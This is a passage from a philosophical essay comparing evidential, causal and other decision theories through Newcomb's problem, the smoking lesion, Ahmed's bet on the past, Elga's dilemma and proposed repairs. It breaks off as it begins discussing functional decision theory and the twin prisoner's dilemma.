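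Lewis granted that this works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also cover people who are only partly rational. A gene might weaken someone's resolve in a way she cannot detect, or she might be unable to tell how strong her desires are until she acts on them. Smoking would then still be evidence that she has the gene, so EDT could recommend abstaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Paul Horwich. An agent may know her beliefs and desires fully without knowing how they produce her choices. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, her choice can surprise her and so give her new evidence.

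Howard Sobel also complained that even when EDT gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reasons. This objection matters if we want to know what makes an act rational, but it matters less for metaphysical neutrality, which requires only acceptable advice.

### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Brian Skyrms pointed out that the metatickle argument describes an agent who has finished deliberating, but doesn't show that she would reach that point, even if she has perfect access to her own mind. He modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent starts with some credence that she will choose each act, then shifts her credence towards whichever act currently looks better.

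In Newcomb's problem, EDT favors one-boxing when the probability that the opaque box is full is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. A gap of exactly 0.001 is worth the $1,000 in the other box. Skyrms supposed that the gap shrinks to nothing as the agent becomes certain of either act. If she starts out undecided, the gap is large and she leans towards one-boxing. As she becomes nearly sure of one-boxing, the gap drops below 0.001 and two-boxing looks better. She then becomes less sure of one-boxing, which widens the gap again. She ends up stuck, almost certain that she will take one box. CDT rules out one-boxing, so the two theories still disagree.

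Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, avoids this problem by changing one assumption. In his model, the agent keeps learning about her own inclinations whatever she is currently inclined to do, so the gap closes and stays closed. She may drift towards one-boxing at first, but when the gap falls below 0.001 she starts to move towards two-boxing, the only act on which her deliberation can settle. Huttegger also thinks Skyrms's state of indecision is fragile. A thoughtful agent has no reason to stop deliberating just because two acts look equally good, if she could still learn something relevant by continuing.

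The obvious objection is that the model reaches two-boxing by assuming that self-examination uncovers everything that links the agent's choice to the contents of the box. A predictor might know things about her that no amount of reflection would reveal. Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can conflict in such cases. He replies that an agent who believes she is in such a case does not see herself as acting "with integrity", meaning that she thinks something besides her credences, utilities and decision rule affects what she does. Huttegger also thinks that Lewis's partly rational agents are no special problem for EDT, since CDT is idealised too, and not everybody can identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories.

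That seems a fair way to compare them, but the reconciliation is much more robust in some cases than in others. Self-knowledge has to reduce the gap to below 0.10 in the smoking case, but to below 0.001 in Newcomb's problem. So in Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT can still disagree if the predictor knows even slightly more about the agent than she does.

So although EDT doesn't use causation, its advice depends on how predictable the agent is to somebody else, which is strange for the theory that was supposed to assume least. Gallow makes this point in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, against one of the contributors, Reuben Stern. Stern thinks the dispute between the theories may come down to the nature of choice. If you have some way of choosing that the predictor cannot foresee, EDT recommends using it to take both boxes. Otherwise, it recommends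 taking one. Gallow answers that only the evidential decision theorist needs to know which is true, because CDT recommends two boxes either way.

### Leaving a blank for causation

A causal decision theorist can aim at neutrality from the other direction, by using the notion of causation without saying what causation is. Lewis's formula is

EU(A) = Cr(K₁) × U(K₁ and A) + … + Cr(Kₙ) × U(Kₙ and A),

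where each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The formula contains no account of causal dependence. One person may think that it consists in regularities, another that it is a basic feature of the world, and both can use the formula.

Joyce is similarly open. For him, the probability of an outcome "if" the agent does A should reflect her own judgements about what she can influence by doing A, and he says causal decision theorists interpret this notion "in a variety of ways". In his own version, she moves probability from the possible worlds in which she doesn't do A to nearby worlds in which she does, guided by her beliefs about causation.

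This works as long as every account of causation agrees about what depends on the act, as they generally do about umbrellas and exams. The various formulations of CDT make equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but some cases don't meet them.

Gibbard and Harper's version requires a fact about what would happen if the agent did A. Suppose she could toss a coin but decides not to. It may be false both that the coin would have landed heads and that it would have landed tails. The weights then don't add up to 1, and the sum is useless. Skyrms and Lewis designed their versions to avoid this problem.

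Another disagreement concerns what counts as a good effect. In an invented case, you can press a button to start a machine that will save a patient. The patient's survival is worth 100, and pressing the button is worth −1 to you. If you don't press it, a backup system will start the machine. On most ordinary views of causation, pressing the button causes the patient's survival, so a rule that credits acts with whatever good they cause would give pressing 99 and waiting 0. But the patient survives either way, so a rule that compares what would happen on each option gives pressing 99 and waiting 100. Causal decision theorists use the second kind of rule. For reasons of this sort, Brian Hedden has suggested that they should call their theory "counterfactual decision theory", though Gallow thinks the change of name unnecessary.

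The sharpest disagreement is over Newcomb's problem. Huw Price and Yang Liu defend an *agency theory* of causation. As Gallow summarises it, C causes E when it would be rational to choose C if E were the only thing you wanted. If one-boxing is a rational way to get a million dollars, then on this theory it causes the earlier prediction, and a causal decision theorist who accepts the theory takes one box. Joyce excludes this result by definition, because he counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if the agent believes that her act has no effect on the prediction. But whatever we call the case, someone facing the boxes would still have to decide whether her choice affects the prediction.

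The agent therefore still has to make an assumption about causation when she fills in her dependency hypotheses. She could spread her credence over the different accounts. With the usual prizes, she should then take one box if her credence in the agency theory is above about 0.001, the same threshold as for the hypothesis that her choices are determined and predicted. Yet the two accounts agree about every payout that anyone will ever observe. It would be odd if a one-in-five-hundred suspicion about the right analysis of the word "cause" could settle how many boxes to take. A two-boxer who wants to avoid this has to reject the agency theory almost completely, which is hardly a neutral position.

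### Causal belief as advice to a deliberator

Price had earlier worked out a third position, which explains causal beliefs by the probabilities an agent uses in deliberation. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, starts from a bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. Then an informant with a reliable crystal ball tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99 per cent of the time. If you use this information, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50.

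Lewis held that credences should normally match the known chances, but he made an exception for evidence of this kind, so it seems he should bet on tails. If not betting is also an option, the informant's news holds only on condition that you bet. Lewis's version of CDT is designed to leave out news that is conditional on your act, so it seems to recommend heads. Lewis knew that cases of foreknowledge were awkward for his theory and wrote that he had "no firm views" about them. Adam Bales and Gallow have both since argued that CDT can handle such cases by itself, so the example may not refute it.

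When chance and evidence conflict, Lewis let the evidence guide our credences, and hardly anyone objects. Price thinks we should treat causation in the same way. He proposes that causal beliefs are a kind of expert guidance about the conditional credences that EDT needs. On this view, B depends causally on A if and only if an expert agent, working out how desirable it would be to bring about A, would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B). EDT and CDT then recommend the same acts, because causal beliefs summarise the probabilities that EDT uses.

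Price denies that this implies the smoker can cause herself to lack the gene by abstaining. He thinks that *from her own point of view* her choice is not evidence about the gene. While she is deliberating, she cannot treat her act as predictable from earlier facts. If she knew of an earlier state that supposedly guaranteed she would smoke, she could abstain and prove the prediction wrong. The philosopher Frank Ramsey made a similar point when he called one's present action an "ultimate contingency".

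To test which correlations a deliberator should take seriously, Price also suggests imagining that a random device assigned the acts. People assigned to abstain would carry the gene just as often as people assigned to smoke, so the correlation between smoking and the gene would disappear and smoking would be better by 10. In Newcomb's problem, Price's advice depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor sees the future, people assigned to take one box would still find the million, and Price recommends one-boxing. A more realistic predictor, who extrapolates from what he knows about people's minds, would do badly at forecasting random assignments, so Price's test would favour taking both boxes.

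Critics will say that Price has merely changed the meaning of "cause", and that the argument for taking both boxes still holds whatever we call the correlation. Price replies that they may keep the older meaning, but must then explain why causation in that sense should guide anyone's choices. Lewis made the same demand about chance, saying that nobody should call a feature of the world "chance" without showing how knowledge of it could constrain rational credence. Price compares the two-boxer to someone who keeps betting on heads, loses nearly every time, and insists that the rewards are going to irrational people.

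I doubt that this would persuade a committed two-boxer. She can answer that she knows what she can change by knowing what causes what, and that Price's definition of causation presupposes the standard of choice she rejects, because his expert reasons evidentially from the start. Terence Horgan had argued that attempts to justify two-boxing always return to the same claims about what would have happened otherwise. Lewis thought the debate "hopelessly deadlocked", and both sides seem to be arguing in a circle.

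On Price's view, there were causes before there were agents, just as there were chances before any creature had credences. But he claims that we can't properly explain what causation is without mentioning deliberation. This is a substantive theory of causation. It helps EDT only by implying that a decision theory that doesn't mention causes leaves nothing out, and someone who wants a neutral decision theory can't simply assume that.

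### What EDT's user gives up

Even if the tickle defence succeeds, leaving causation out of the rule makes it harder to use. Medical statistics might supply the 0.20 and the 0.02, but the agent needs the probability of cancer, given each act, for a person with her urges and her thoughts about them, and nobody publishes those figures. The easiest way to estimate them is to reason that the gene works through the urge and that smoking does no harm, which is causal reasoning. Price concedes the point, comparing people who think in causal terms to programmers who are more comfortable in C++ than in machine code. EDT permits such reasoning because it excludes causation only from the rule, not from the agent's beliefs. But someone who gave up causal beliefs altogether, as Russell might have wished, would often struggle to work out her conditional credences.

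EDT can also change what its user does in ordinary life when self-knowledge does not remove the correlation. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a voter who values her candidate's victory at 100, defeat at −100, and the trouble of voting at −1. The chance that her vote decides the election is about 0.0001, so on the causal calculation voting has an expected benefit of about 0.02, which is too small to outweigh the trouble. But she thinks that one or two per cent of her candidate's supporters will make the same decision as she does, for the same reasons. If her voting is evidence that they will vote too, and so raises the probability of victory by more than half a percentage point, EDT recommends voting.

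EDT can also recommend paying to stay ignorant, as Skyrms observed. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor will show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay $100,000. Once you have seen the contents, you will take both boxes whatever they are, as EDT recommends. But taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so EDT assigns looking an expected value of only $11,000. If you pay and then take only the opaque box, you can expect $990,000 minus the fee, or $890,000, so EDT recommends paying. A causal decision theorist would keep the $100,000, because looking does not change what is in the box and the information cannot hurt her. Nielsen has argued that only CDT respects the value of information.

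An evidential decision theorist may reply that people who pay end up with far more money on average than people who look. That is true, but the two sides disagree about which averages should count. If the agent could deliberate until her choice gave her no evidence about what was in the box, as in Huttegger's model, she would take both boxes and refuse to pay. She would then lose no money by using EDT, even though it ignores causation. If some of the correlation remains after she has learned everything she can about herself, then by the causal standard she wastes the $100,000 and forgoes another $1,000 by leaving the second box.

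## Does causal decision theory give good advice if the world is deterministic?

If determinism is true, an agent who imagines acting differently has to imagine a different past or a violation of the laws of nature. Arif Ahmed uses this difficulty to construct a bet on which CDT seems to give the wrong advice.

### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

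| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is still free to take either bet. Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. But in a deterministic world, nobody who faces this choice wins or loses $10. If she takes Bet 1, the past caused her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

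P needs more careful wording. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on Ahmed's argument, doubts that P in this form is outside Suzie's causal control, because P implies something about what she will do. If she does control it, a causal decision theorist can consistently take Bet 2. Ahmed's full version avoids this problem. In it, Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2, and P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws that actually hold, determines that she lowers her hand. Whether P is true depends on how things stood on that day, which she cannot affect.

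Let p be her credence in P. On the causal calculation, Bet 1 is worth

p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = 11p − 1 dollars,

and Bet 2 is worth

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = 11p − 10 dollars.

CDT therefore recommends Bet 1 by $9, whatever p is.

This calculation uses the same p for both bets, which requires an assumption about what would have happened if Suzie had acted differently. In CDT, that assumption usually comes from David Lewis. On his account, if you had acted differently, the world would have been exactly like ours until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" would have violated our laws of nature, perhaps by making a neuron fire that in fact didn't. After that, the world would have obeyed our laws again. Nothing in 10 million BC would have been different, so P is equally probable whichever bet she imagines taking.

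A causal decision theorist could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, perhaps by tiny differences that go all the way back. Then P would be true if Suzie lowered her hand and false if she raised it, so CDT would recommend Bet 2. But Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a mirror image of the case in which this version of CDT fails. The payoffs are the same, but the bet is on whether the laws, whatever they are, combine with the state the universe was *actually* in yesterday to make her lower her hand. This proposition depends on the laws, which she is holding fixed, so raising her hand again looks $9 better, and she loses $1.

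### Why nobody has to predict anything

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's record connects the agent's choice to the money, and she may doubt that the record applies to her. Defenders of EDT also argue that self-knowledge can weaken the connection. In the past bet, the connection is a matter of logic. If determinism is true, P is true exactly when Suzie lowers her hand, whatever she knows about herself. Billy needs no other information about her, because he can settle the bet by watching her hand.

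Agents who take Bet 1 also lack a consolation that two-boxers have. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, one two-boxer in a hundred leaves with $1,001,000, but no agent whose choice is determined can take Bet 1 and win.

Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. The blog post's author does not share his intuition, and a committed causal decision theorist can take Bet 1 and call the lost dollar bad luck. Her argument for Bet 1 is the same as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But the argument is harder to accept here, because she can be certain before she takes Bet 1 that she will lose.

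Her certainty depends on her belief in determinism. If the past and the laws do not settle what she does, P is false, and Bet 2 loses $10. Suppose her credence in determinism is c, and her choice of bet tells her nothing about whether determinism is true. On EDT, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth

c × $1 − (1 − c) × $10 = 11c − 10 dollars,

so EDT recommends Bet 2 if c is above 9/11, or about 0.82. CDT recommends Bet 1 to someone who is sure of determinism and to someone who is sure it is false. That makes it silent about determinism, and in this case silence loses the determinist a dollar.

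### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) uses two decision problems to show that the trouble extends beyond one odd bet and affects a very wide class of theories.

In *Betting on the laws*, D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws, such as Newton's, hold without exception. Your evidence makes D more likely than not. You endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. Being right is worth 1 to you, being wrong is worth 0, and nothing else matters. You are certain that your choice affects neither the laws nor the distant past. It seems obvious that you should endorse D.

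In *Newcomb on the past*, you have the same beliefs and the same two acts, but you want different things. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand. You would greatly like H to be true, and you would slightly prefer to keep your hand down. Since you cannot affect H, keeping your hand down gets you the small benefit whether or not H is true. Causal decision theorists use the same reasoning to justify taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they should keep their hands down here.

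To endorse D, she needs to treat the laws as fixed when she imagines the other act. To keep her hand down in *Newcomb on the past*, she needs to treat the past as fixed. Elga proves that no single supposition rule can deliver both verdicts. The proof can be put as follows, with "up" and "down" for the two positions of the hand:

1. Endorsing D is better than denying it only if P(D if up) > P(not-D if down).
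2. Keeping the hand down is better in *Newcomb on the past*, however small the benefit of doing so, only if P(H if up) ≤ P(H if down).
3. If D is true and your hand is up, then H is true. So P(D if up) ≤ P(H if up).
4. If H is true and your hand is down, then D is false. So P(H if down) ≤ P(not-D if down).
5. Steps 2, 3 and 4 together give P(D if up) ≤ P(not-D if down), which contradicts step 1.

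The argument covers any theory that scores an act by its expected utility on the supposition that you perform it. EDT rejects the second verdict, as it rejects two-boxing. CDT with a fixed past has to reject the first, for a reason Kment explains. Suppose you are going to endorse D, and D is true. If you had denied D instead, with the past unchanged, your act would have violated D, so D would have been false and your denial correct. Denying D therefore scores at least as well as endorsing it, however strong the evidence for D, which is bad advice for someone who only wants to speak the truth.

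In a deterministic world, you can't compare different acts while holding both the complete past and the laws fixed, because together they are compatible with only one act. If they require you to raise your hand, a world with the same past and laws in which you keep it down is a contradiction. *Decision-making under determinism* describes why it is still natural to hold both fixed, which is that you can't change either. For example, if your twin faced a similar decision yesterday, your choice may be evidence about what your twin did, but you can't change what your twin did.

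Uncertainty about the past and the laws does not help. Suppose your credence is 0.9 in D and 0.5 in H, and you try to keep both credences when you imagine raising your hand. D and a raised hand together entail H, so your credence in H would have to be at least 0.9. Elga shows that no supposition rule can leave both credences unchanged once your credence in D is above one half.

Some of the replies that Elga surveys require a claim about what laws are or what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Adam Bales has some sympathy for the idea that, if laws merely summarise what happens, choices influence them. Other philosophers allow the past to depend on present choices, partly because of work in statistical mechanics. Three other replies try to preserve more of CDT.

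### Fusco's shifting credences

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, wants to keep both of Elga's verdicts. Her reply relies on the fact that an agent's credences can change during deliberation.

Suppose you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. Last night an excellent predictor left $10 for you in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go. You start 75 per cent confident that you will stay, and equally confident that she predicted it. Under causal decision theory, staying then has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75. So you lean towards staying, which makes you more confident that she predicted it, and this makes staying look even better.

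In a variant of this case, a different predictor put $20 in your bank account if she predicted you would stay. You can also collect $5 by going to Secaucus. Going is $5 better whatever she predicted, so you take the bus. On the way, you become increasingly confident that the $20 is not in your account.

You started with the same credences both times and finished with different ones. Fusco thinks Elga's problems work the same way. Elga's proof shows that no single set of credences supports both endorsing D and keeping your hand down. But Fusco says that your credences in the two problems have diverged by the time you act. In one you have become confident that the past and the laws led you to raise your hand, and in the other that they led you to keep it down. If you face both problems at once, you add up the payoffs, and you have a Newcomb problem only if the small benefit of keeping your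 hand down is greater than the prize for being right about D.

The reply doesn't work for Ahmed's bet. Bet 1 scores $9 more than Bet 2 at every value of p, so letting p change during deliberation doesn't alter which bet scores higher.

It also seems to need more than shifting credences in Elga's pair. In New Jersey, you can imagine going to Secaucus while the prediction stays the same, because the predictor would simply have been wrong. But if D is true, what D implies about your hand cannot be wrong. Suppose you hold H fixed, as two-boxing reasoning requires, and have become nearly certain that you will endorse D. If your credence in D is 0.9, your credence in H must now be close to 0.9 or higher. If you kept your hand down with H still true, D would be false, so denying D scores about 0.9 or more. Endorsing D also scores about 0.9, so it has not become the better act. The inequalities in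 Elga's proof rule out a strict preference for endorsing D at any stage of deliberation, unless you stop holding H fixed.

Fusco anticipates part of this worry. She denies that her view implies that the past or the laws would have been different if you had acted otherwise, and she thinks we can decide what to do without settling whether they would have been. But comparing your options also requires a score for the act you reject, and that score depends on what you change when you imagine performing it.

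### Selective causal decision theory

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) agree with Ahmed about the past bet but think CDT needs only a small repair. They describe Simone, who is sure of determinism and is offered a bet on a proposition about the past in which she has credence 0.99. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet.

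By CDT's calculation, betting is worth almost $9,900. Yet betting can only lose Simone $10. It is true that she would win a car if she bet and the proposition were true, but that would take a breach of the laws. Sandgren and Williamson call such a counterfactual true but irrelevant, and they say it would be wishful to act on it. Their *Selective Causal Decision Theory* has three steps:

1. For each act, cross out every combination of the act with a dependency hypothesis (a specification of what depends on her acts) that she knows would break the actual laws.
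2. Scale up her credences in the remaining hypotheses for that act so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate causal expected utility with those credences.

In the past bet, Suzie doesn't know whether P is true, but she knows that taking Bet 1 and winning $10 would break the laws. Crossing out that outcome leaves Bet 1 with a certain loss of $1. Crossing out the $10 loss leaves Bet 2 with a certain gain of $1, so she takes Bet 2. (The published version pays $2 for this win, which makes no difference.)

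In Newcomb's problem, a determinist believes that some of the outcomes would break the laws of nature, but she does not know which, so she rules none of them out. She therefore takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. Sandgren and Williamson can thus agree with Ahmed about the past without endorsing one-boxing.

Sandgren and Williamson deny that excluding outcomes in this way amounts to evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist would ignore the $10 prize because taking Bet 1 is conclusive evidence that she will not get it. They ignore it because of what the agent believes about the laws, regardless of what her choice would be evidence for. Ahmed argues that a theory cannot be causal unless it gives some weight to worlds that are certainly not actual. Sandgren and Williamson reply that a causal decision theorist may decide which outcomes to take seriously before she calculates.

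The advice she gets depends on how sure she must be that an outcome would break the laws before she crosses it out. Suppose her credence that P determines her to take Bet 2 is 0.99, and so is her credence that not-P determines her to take Bet 1. If she crosses out only what is certain to break the laws, she crosses out nothing, and the advice is again to take Bet 1. If the threshold is 0.99, the advice may change when her credence drops to 0.9899. She could instead cross out whatever she *knows* would break the laws, but then her decision depends on a theory of knowledge. Sandgren and Williamson don't choose among these options.

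The repair doesn't help with *Betting on the laws*, because the rule still uses CDT's counterfactuals. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by the same two philosophers, deals with that case separately and makes two proposals. One adds impossible worlds, in which an agent can act differently while the past and the laws stay the same. The other changes how the decision problem is described.

Kment also has a counterexample to the combined package. Yesterday somebody tossed a coin with a 60 per cent chance of tails, and you don't know how it landed. You are certain that determinism is true. As before, P is the proposition that the past and the actual laws make you lower your hand. If you raise your hand, you win $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads. If you lower it, you win $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. P is false of people who raise their hands, so they win only if the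 coin landed heads, which happens 40 per cent of the time. P is true of people who lower their hands, so they win whenever it landed tails, which happens 60 per cent of the time.

Both acts are compatible with winning and with losing, so the theory as Kment states it discards no outcomes and recommends raising your hand. Crossing out combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses, as in the three steps above, does not change the recommendation. With a credence of one half in P, raising your hand then scores 0.57 and lowering it scores 0.43. The theory removes impossible winnings that fill a whole cell of the table, but leaves those that share a cell with possible winnings.

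### Kment's mixture of the two theories

Kment thinks CDT is mistaken to focus on what an act would bring about. He thinks an agent should accept the facts that her decision does not causally affect, which he calls the *unaffected facts*, and ask which option is best given those facts. They include the laws and, unless causes can work backwards, the whole past. If the unaffected facts rule out an act, she cannot evaluate it by imagining that they were different, so she evaluates each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

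It follows that she should use EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine whether she performs the act, and CDT on the assumption that they do not:

U(A) = w × EDT score of A if determined + (1 − w) × CDT score of A if not determined.

The weight w is her credence that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, given that they allow A. In the past bet, she is certain of determinism, so w is 1. Bet 1 scores −1 and Bet 2 scores 1, so she takes Bet 2. The rule also gives the right answer in Kment's coin case, where raising the hand scores 0.4 and lowering it scores 0.6.

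Newcomb's problem is more awkward for Kment. Suppose she starts with a credence of one half that the opaque box is full. If she is certain that her choice is undetermined, taking one box scores $500,000 and taking both scores $501,000. If she is certain that it is determined, taking one box scores $990,000 and taking both scores $11,000. Kment therefore recommends taking both boxes to people who reject determinism and taking one box to people who are certain of it.

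Most people are not certain whether determinism is true. Take someone whose credence in determinism is 0.1 and who thinks that, if she is determined, she is equally likely to take one box or two. The assumption that the unaffected facts allow her to take one box rules out half of the determined possibilities and none of the undetermined ones, so w, her credence in determinism given that assumption, is about 0.053. Assuming instead that they allow her to take two boxes gives the same w. Under the rule, the expected payoff is then about $526,000 for one box and $475,000 for two. If the other figures stay the same, the rule favours one-boxing once her credence in determinism is above about 0.2 per cent. So it will rarely recommend two boxes to anyone with ordinary doubts about free will, and a causal decision theorist with such doubts who adopts it will usually have to give up the two-boxing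 verdict that led her to CDT.

Critics have also objected to sudden jumps in theories of this kind. Imagine an agent who is certain that the unaffected facts give one of her acts a chance of 99 per cent, then 99.9 per cent, then 99.99 per cent. Under Kment's rule, two-boxing remains $1,000 better throughout. When she becomes certain that the facts *determine* her act, one-boxing is suddenly better by $979,000. Kment replies that we should expect a jump. Until then, the facts allow both acts, so assuming that they allow one of them gives her no information about the box. Once she is certain of determinism, assuming that they allow one-boxing amounts to assuming that she will one-box. This explains the jump, but it may not reassure someone who finds it implausible that so much should depend on the last 0.01 per cent.

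The rule usually recommends endorsing a law you believe, but Kment accepts an exception. You are certain that exactly one of three messages is true, and know the chance of each:

- 60 per cent: the law L holds, and the past and L determine that you deny L.
- 10 per cent: L holds, and the past and L determine that you assert L.
- 30 per cent: L is false, the laws are indeterministic, and you have a one-in-seven chance of asserting L.

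Your credence in L is 0.7. To score asserting L, Kment drops the first message, which rules that act out. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.4, and those where L is true have a probability of 0.1, so asserting L scores 1/4. To score denying L, he drops the second message. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.9, and those where L is false have a probability of 0.3, so denying L scores 1/3. He therefore recommends denying L, even though 70 per cent of the people who assert it in this situation are right, compared with only 30 per cent of those who deny it. On reflection, Kment finds this verdict plausible, because he thinks anyone who rejects EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem should not be swayed by such percentages. But one of the reasons for changing CDT was to avoid advice to bet against well-supported laws.

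### Does a determined agent have anything to decide?

All these theories assume that Suzie has a choice. If she doesn't, there is nothing to advise her on, so CDT can't give her bad advice. Howard Sobel argued that an agent facing an infallible predictor cannot consistently think that both acts are open to her. People discussing Newcomb's problem on forums often make a similar argument that if someone can predict your choice perfectly, you have no choice, so it makes no sense to ask what you should do.

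This argument proves too much for anyone who wants to give advice in a deterministic world, because every choice there is predictable in principle, including whether to carry an umbrella. A *compatibilist*, who thinks that free choice and determinism can both exist, will add that predictability doesn't take the choice away. For example, your friends can be sure that you won't accept a job you hate, since they know how you weigh your reasons.

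James Joyce gives a more careful version. He allows that an agent whose acts are determined can make ordinary decisions, because she can describe the possibilities without mentioning what determines her act. When she decides whether to take an umbrella, she only needs to distinguish "rain" from "no rain". In the past bet, the payoffs depend on what determines her act, so she can't leave it out. Joyce thinks she is then trying to find something out rather than exercising agency, and that nothing follows about what she should do.

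Sandgren and Williamson object that caring about a deterministic hypothesis should not stop a decision from being a decision. They imagine a bet that pays $200 or loses $100, depending on which of two pasts has determined you to take it. Someone practically certain of the winning past should take the bet, and someone practically certain of the losing one should refuse, so "Do what you will" would be useless advice to either of them.

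They also describe a choice among three acts, A₁, A₂ and A₃. Each of three hypotheses about the past rules out a different act, so two are always open. A₁ pays 100 if the first hypothesis is true, but that hypothesis rules out A₁, so anyone who takes it gets nothing. Anyone who takes A₂ or A₃ gets 10. Joyce has to allow that the agent has a real choice, whichever hypothesis is true. But if the agent gives weight to every outcome, a high credence in the first hypothesis will lead her to take A₁. If she waits to find out which two acts are open, she gets no advice.

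Kment's objection concerns someone who is nearly certain of determinism. Betting on determinism wins her $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses her $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. On Joyce's reasoning, she makes a real decision only if determinism is false, so she should consider only that possibility. It follows that she should bet on indeterminism to win $1, which is hard to accept because she is nearly certain to lose $1,000,000 by doing so.

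Another forum post, *Decisions are not about changing the world*, keeps the idea of decisions but holds that they are about learning which world you live in. In the smoking lesion case, it counts eight possible worlds, which differ in whether the agent has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer. When she "decides" to smoke, four remain, and test results later show which is actual. The post ranks the acts by the expected utility of the worlds compatible with each, and recommends smoking. It adds that the analysis would be the same if the desire to smoke caused cancer directly.

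Applied to the past bet, this approach favours Bet 2, because someone who learns she has taken it learns that she is $1 better off. But deciding differs from learning, because Suzie can learn the result of a medical test by waiting for it, but she can't lower her hand by waiting. And if choosing were only learning, a person who took Bet 1 would have learned something true about her world, and we could not say she had made a mistake.

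The compatibilist has a better account, on which the past determines what Suzie does partly by determining how she deliberates. Kment asks why the unaffected facts couldn't determine her action by determining that she makes a genuine decision to perform it. Suzie doesn't know which bet she will take until she has thought about it, so she can treat both as open while she thinks, even if she can't change the past or break the laws. Defenders of CDT therefore can't avoid the past bet by denying that she has a decision to make.

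### What neutrality costs CDT

The replies give the following advice to someone who is certain of determinism, or, in *Betting on the laws*, confident of a deterministic law:

| Theory | Past bet | *Betting on the laws* | Newcomb's problem | What it adds to the expected-utility sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with a fixed past | Bet 1 | Denying is never worse | Both boxes | A view of what would have happened otherwise |
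| Fusco's CDT | Bet 1 | Endorse, on her account | Both boxes | The above, and credences that shift in deliberation |
| Selective CDT | Bet 2 | Needs a separate repair | Both boxes | A test for which outcomes to cross out |
| Kment's rule | Bet 2 | Endorse, with exceptions | One box | A distinction between affected and unaffected facts |
| EDT | Bet 2 | Endorse | One box | Nothing beyond conditional probabilities |

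CDT can be neutral about determinism in the sense that its user supplies a credence instead of building an answer into the theory. Return to the agent who is unsure of determinism and thinks she is equally likely to take either bet if she is determined. Selective CDT and Kment's rule both recommend Bet 2 if her credence in determinism is above 0.9, and Bet 1 if it is below. (EDT's threshold is 0.82, because it does not shift weight towards indeterminism when it considers an act.)

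But Selective CDT and Kment's rule are both more complicated than the theory that she should choose the act with the best effects. Under Selective CDT, she also needs to know which outcomes would break the laws, and under Kment's rule, she needs to know which facts her decision leaves unaffected. In a deterministic world, yesterday's state and the laws entail tomorrow's state, and tomorrow's state and the laws entail yesterday's. The laws combined with yesterday's state are therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds as the laws combined with tomorrow's state. Kment has to count the first combination as unaffected by her decision and the second as possibly affected, so his rule needs a finer distinction between facts than possible worlds can provide.

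A causal decision theorist who wants to take Bet 2, endorse well-supported laws *and* take both boxes has only one option, Selective CDT with its extra repair, and it still gives her the wrong advice in Kment's coin case. If she keeps the simple theory instead, she has to take Bet 1 and lose a dollar for certain. She would also have to make a much larger concession, that when she only wants to speak the truth, no evidence for a deterministic law could make endorsing it better than denying it.

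## What does functional decision theory ask you to believe about yourself and about other possible worlds?

A causal decision theorist in a deterministic world has to imagine a small breach of the laws of nature whenever she considers an act she won't perform. A follower of FDT has to imagine a mathematical impossibility. She treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and on a given input that function can no more have a different output than 6288 + 1048 can equal something other than 7336. No possible world matches what she imagines when she considers an option she won't take. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Some people who like FDT disagree, and think the theory depends on claims about what an agent is or which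 worlds exist.

### One computation in two rooms

In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, you and an exact psychological copy of you sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each of you must cooperate or defect. You both know that you reason in the same way. Your winnings are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

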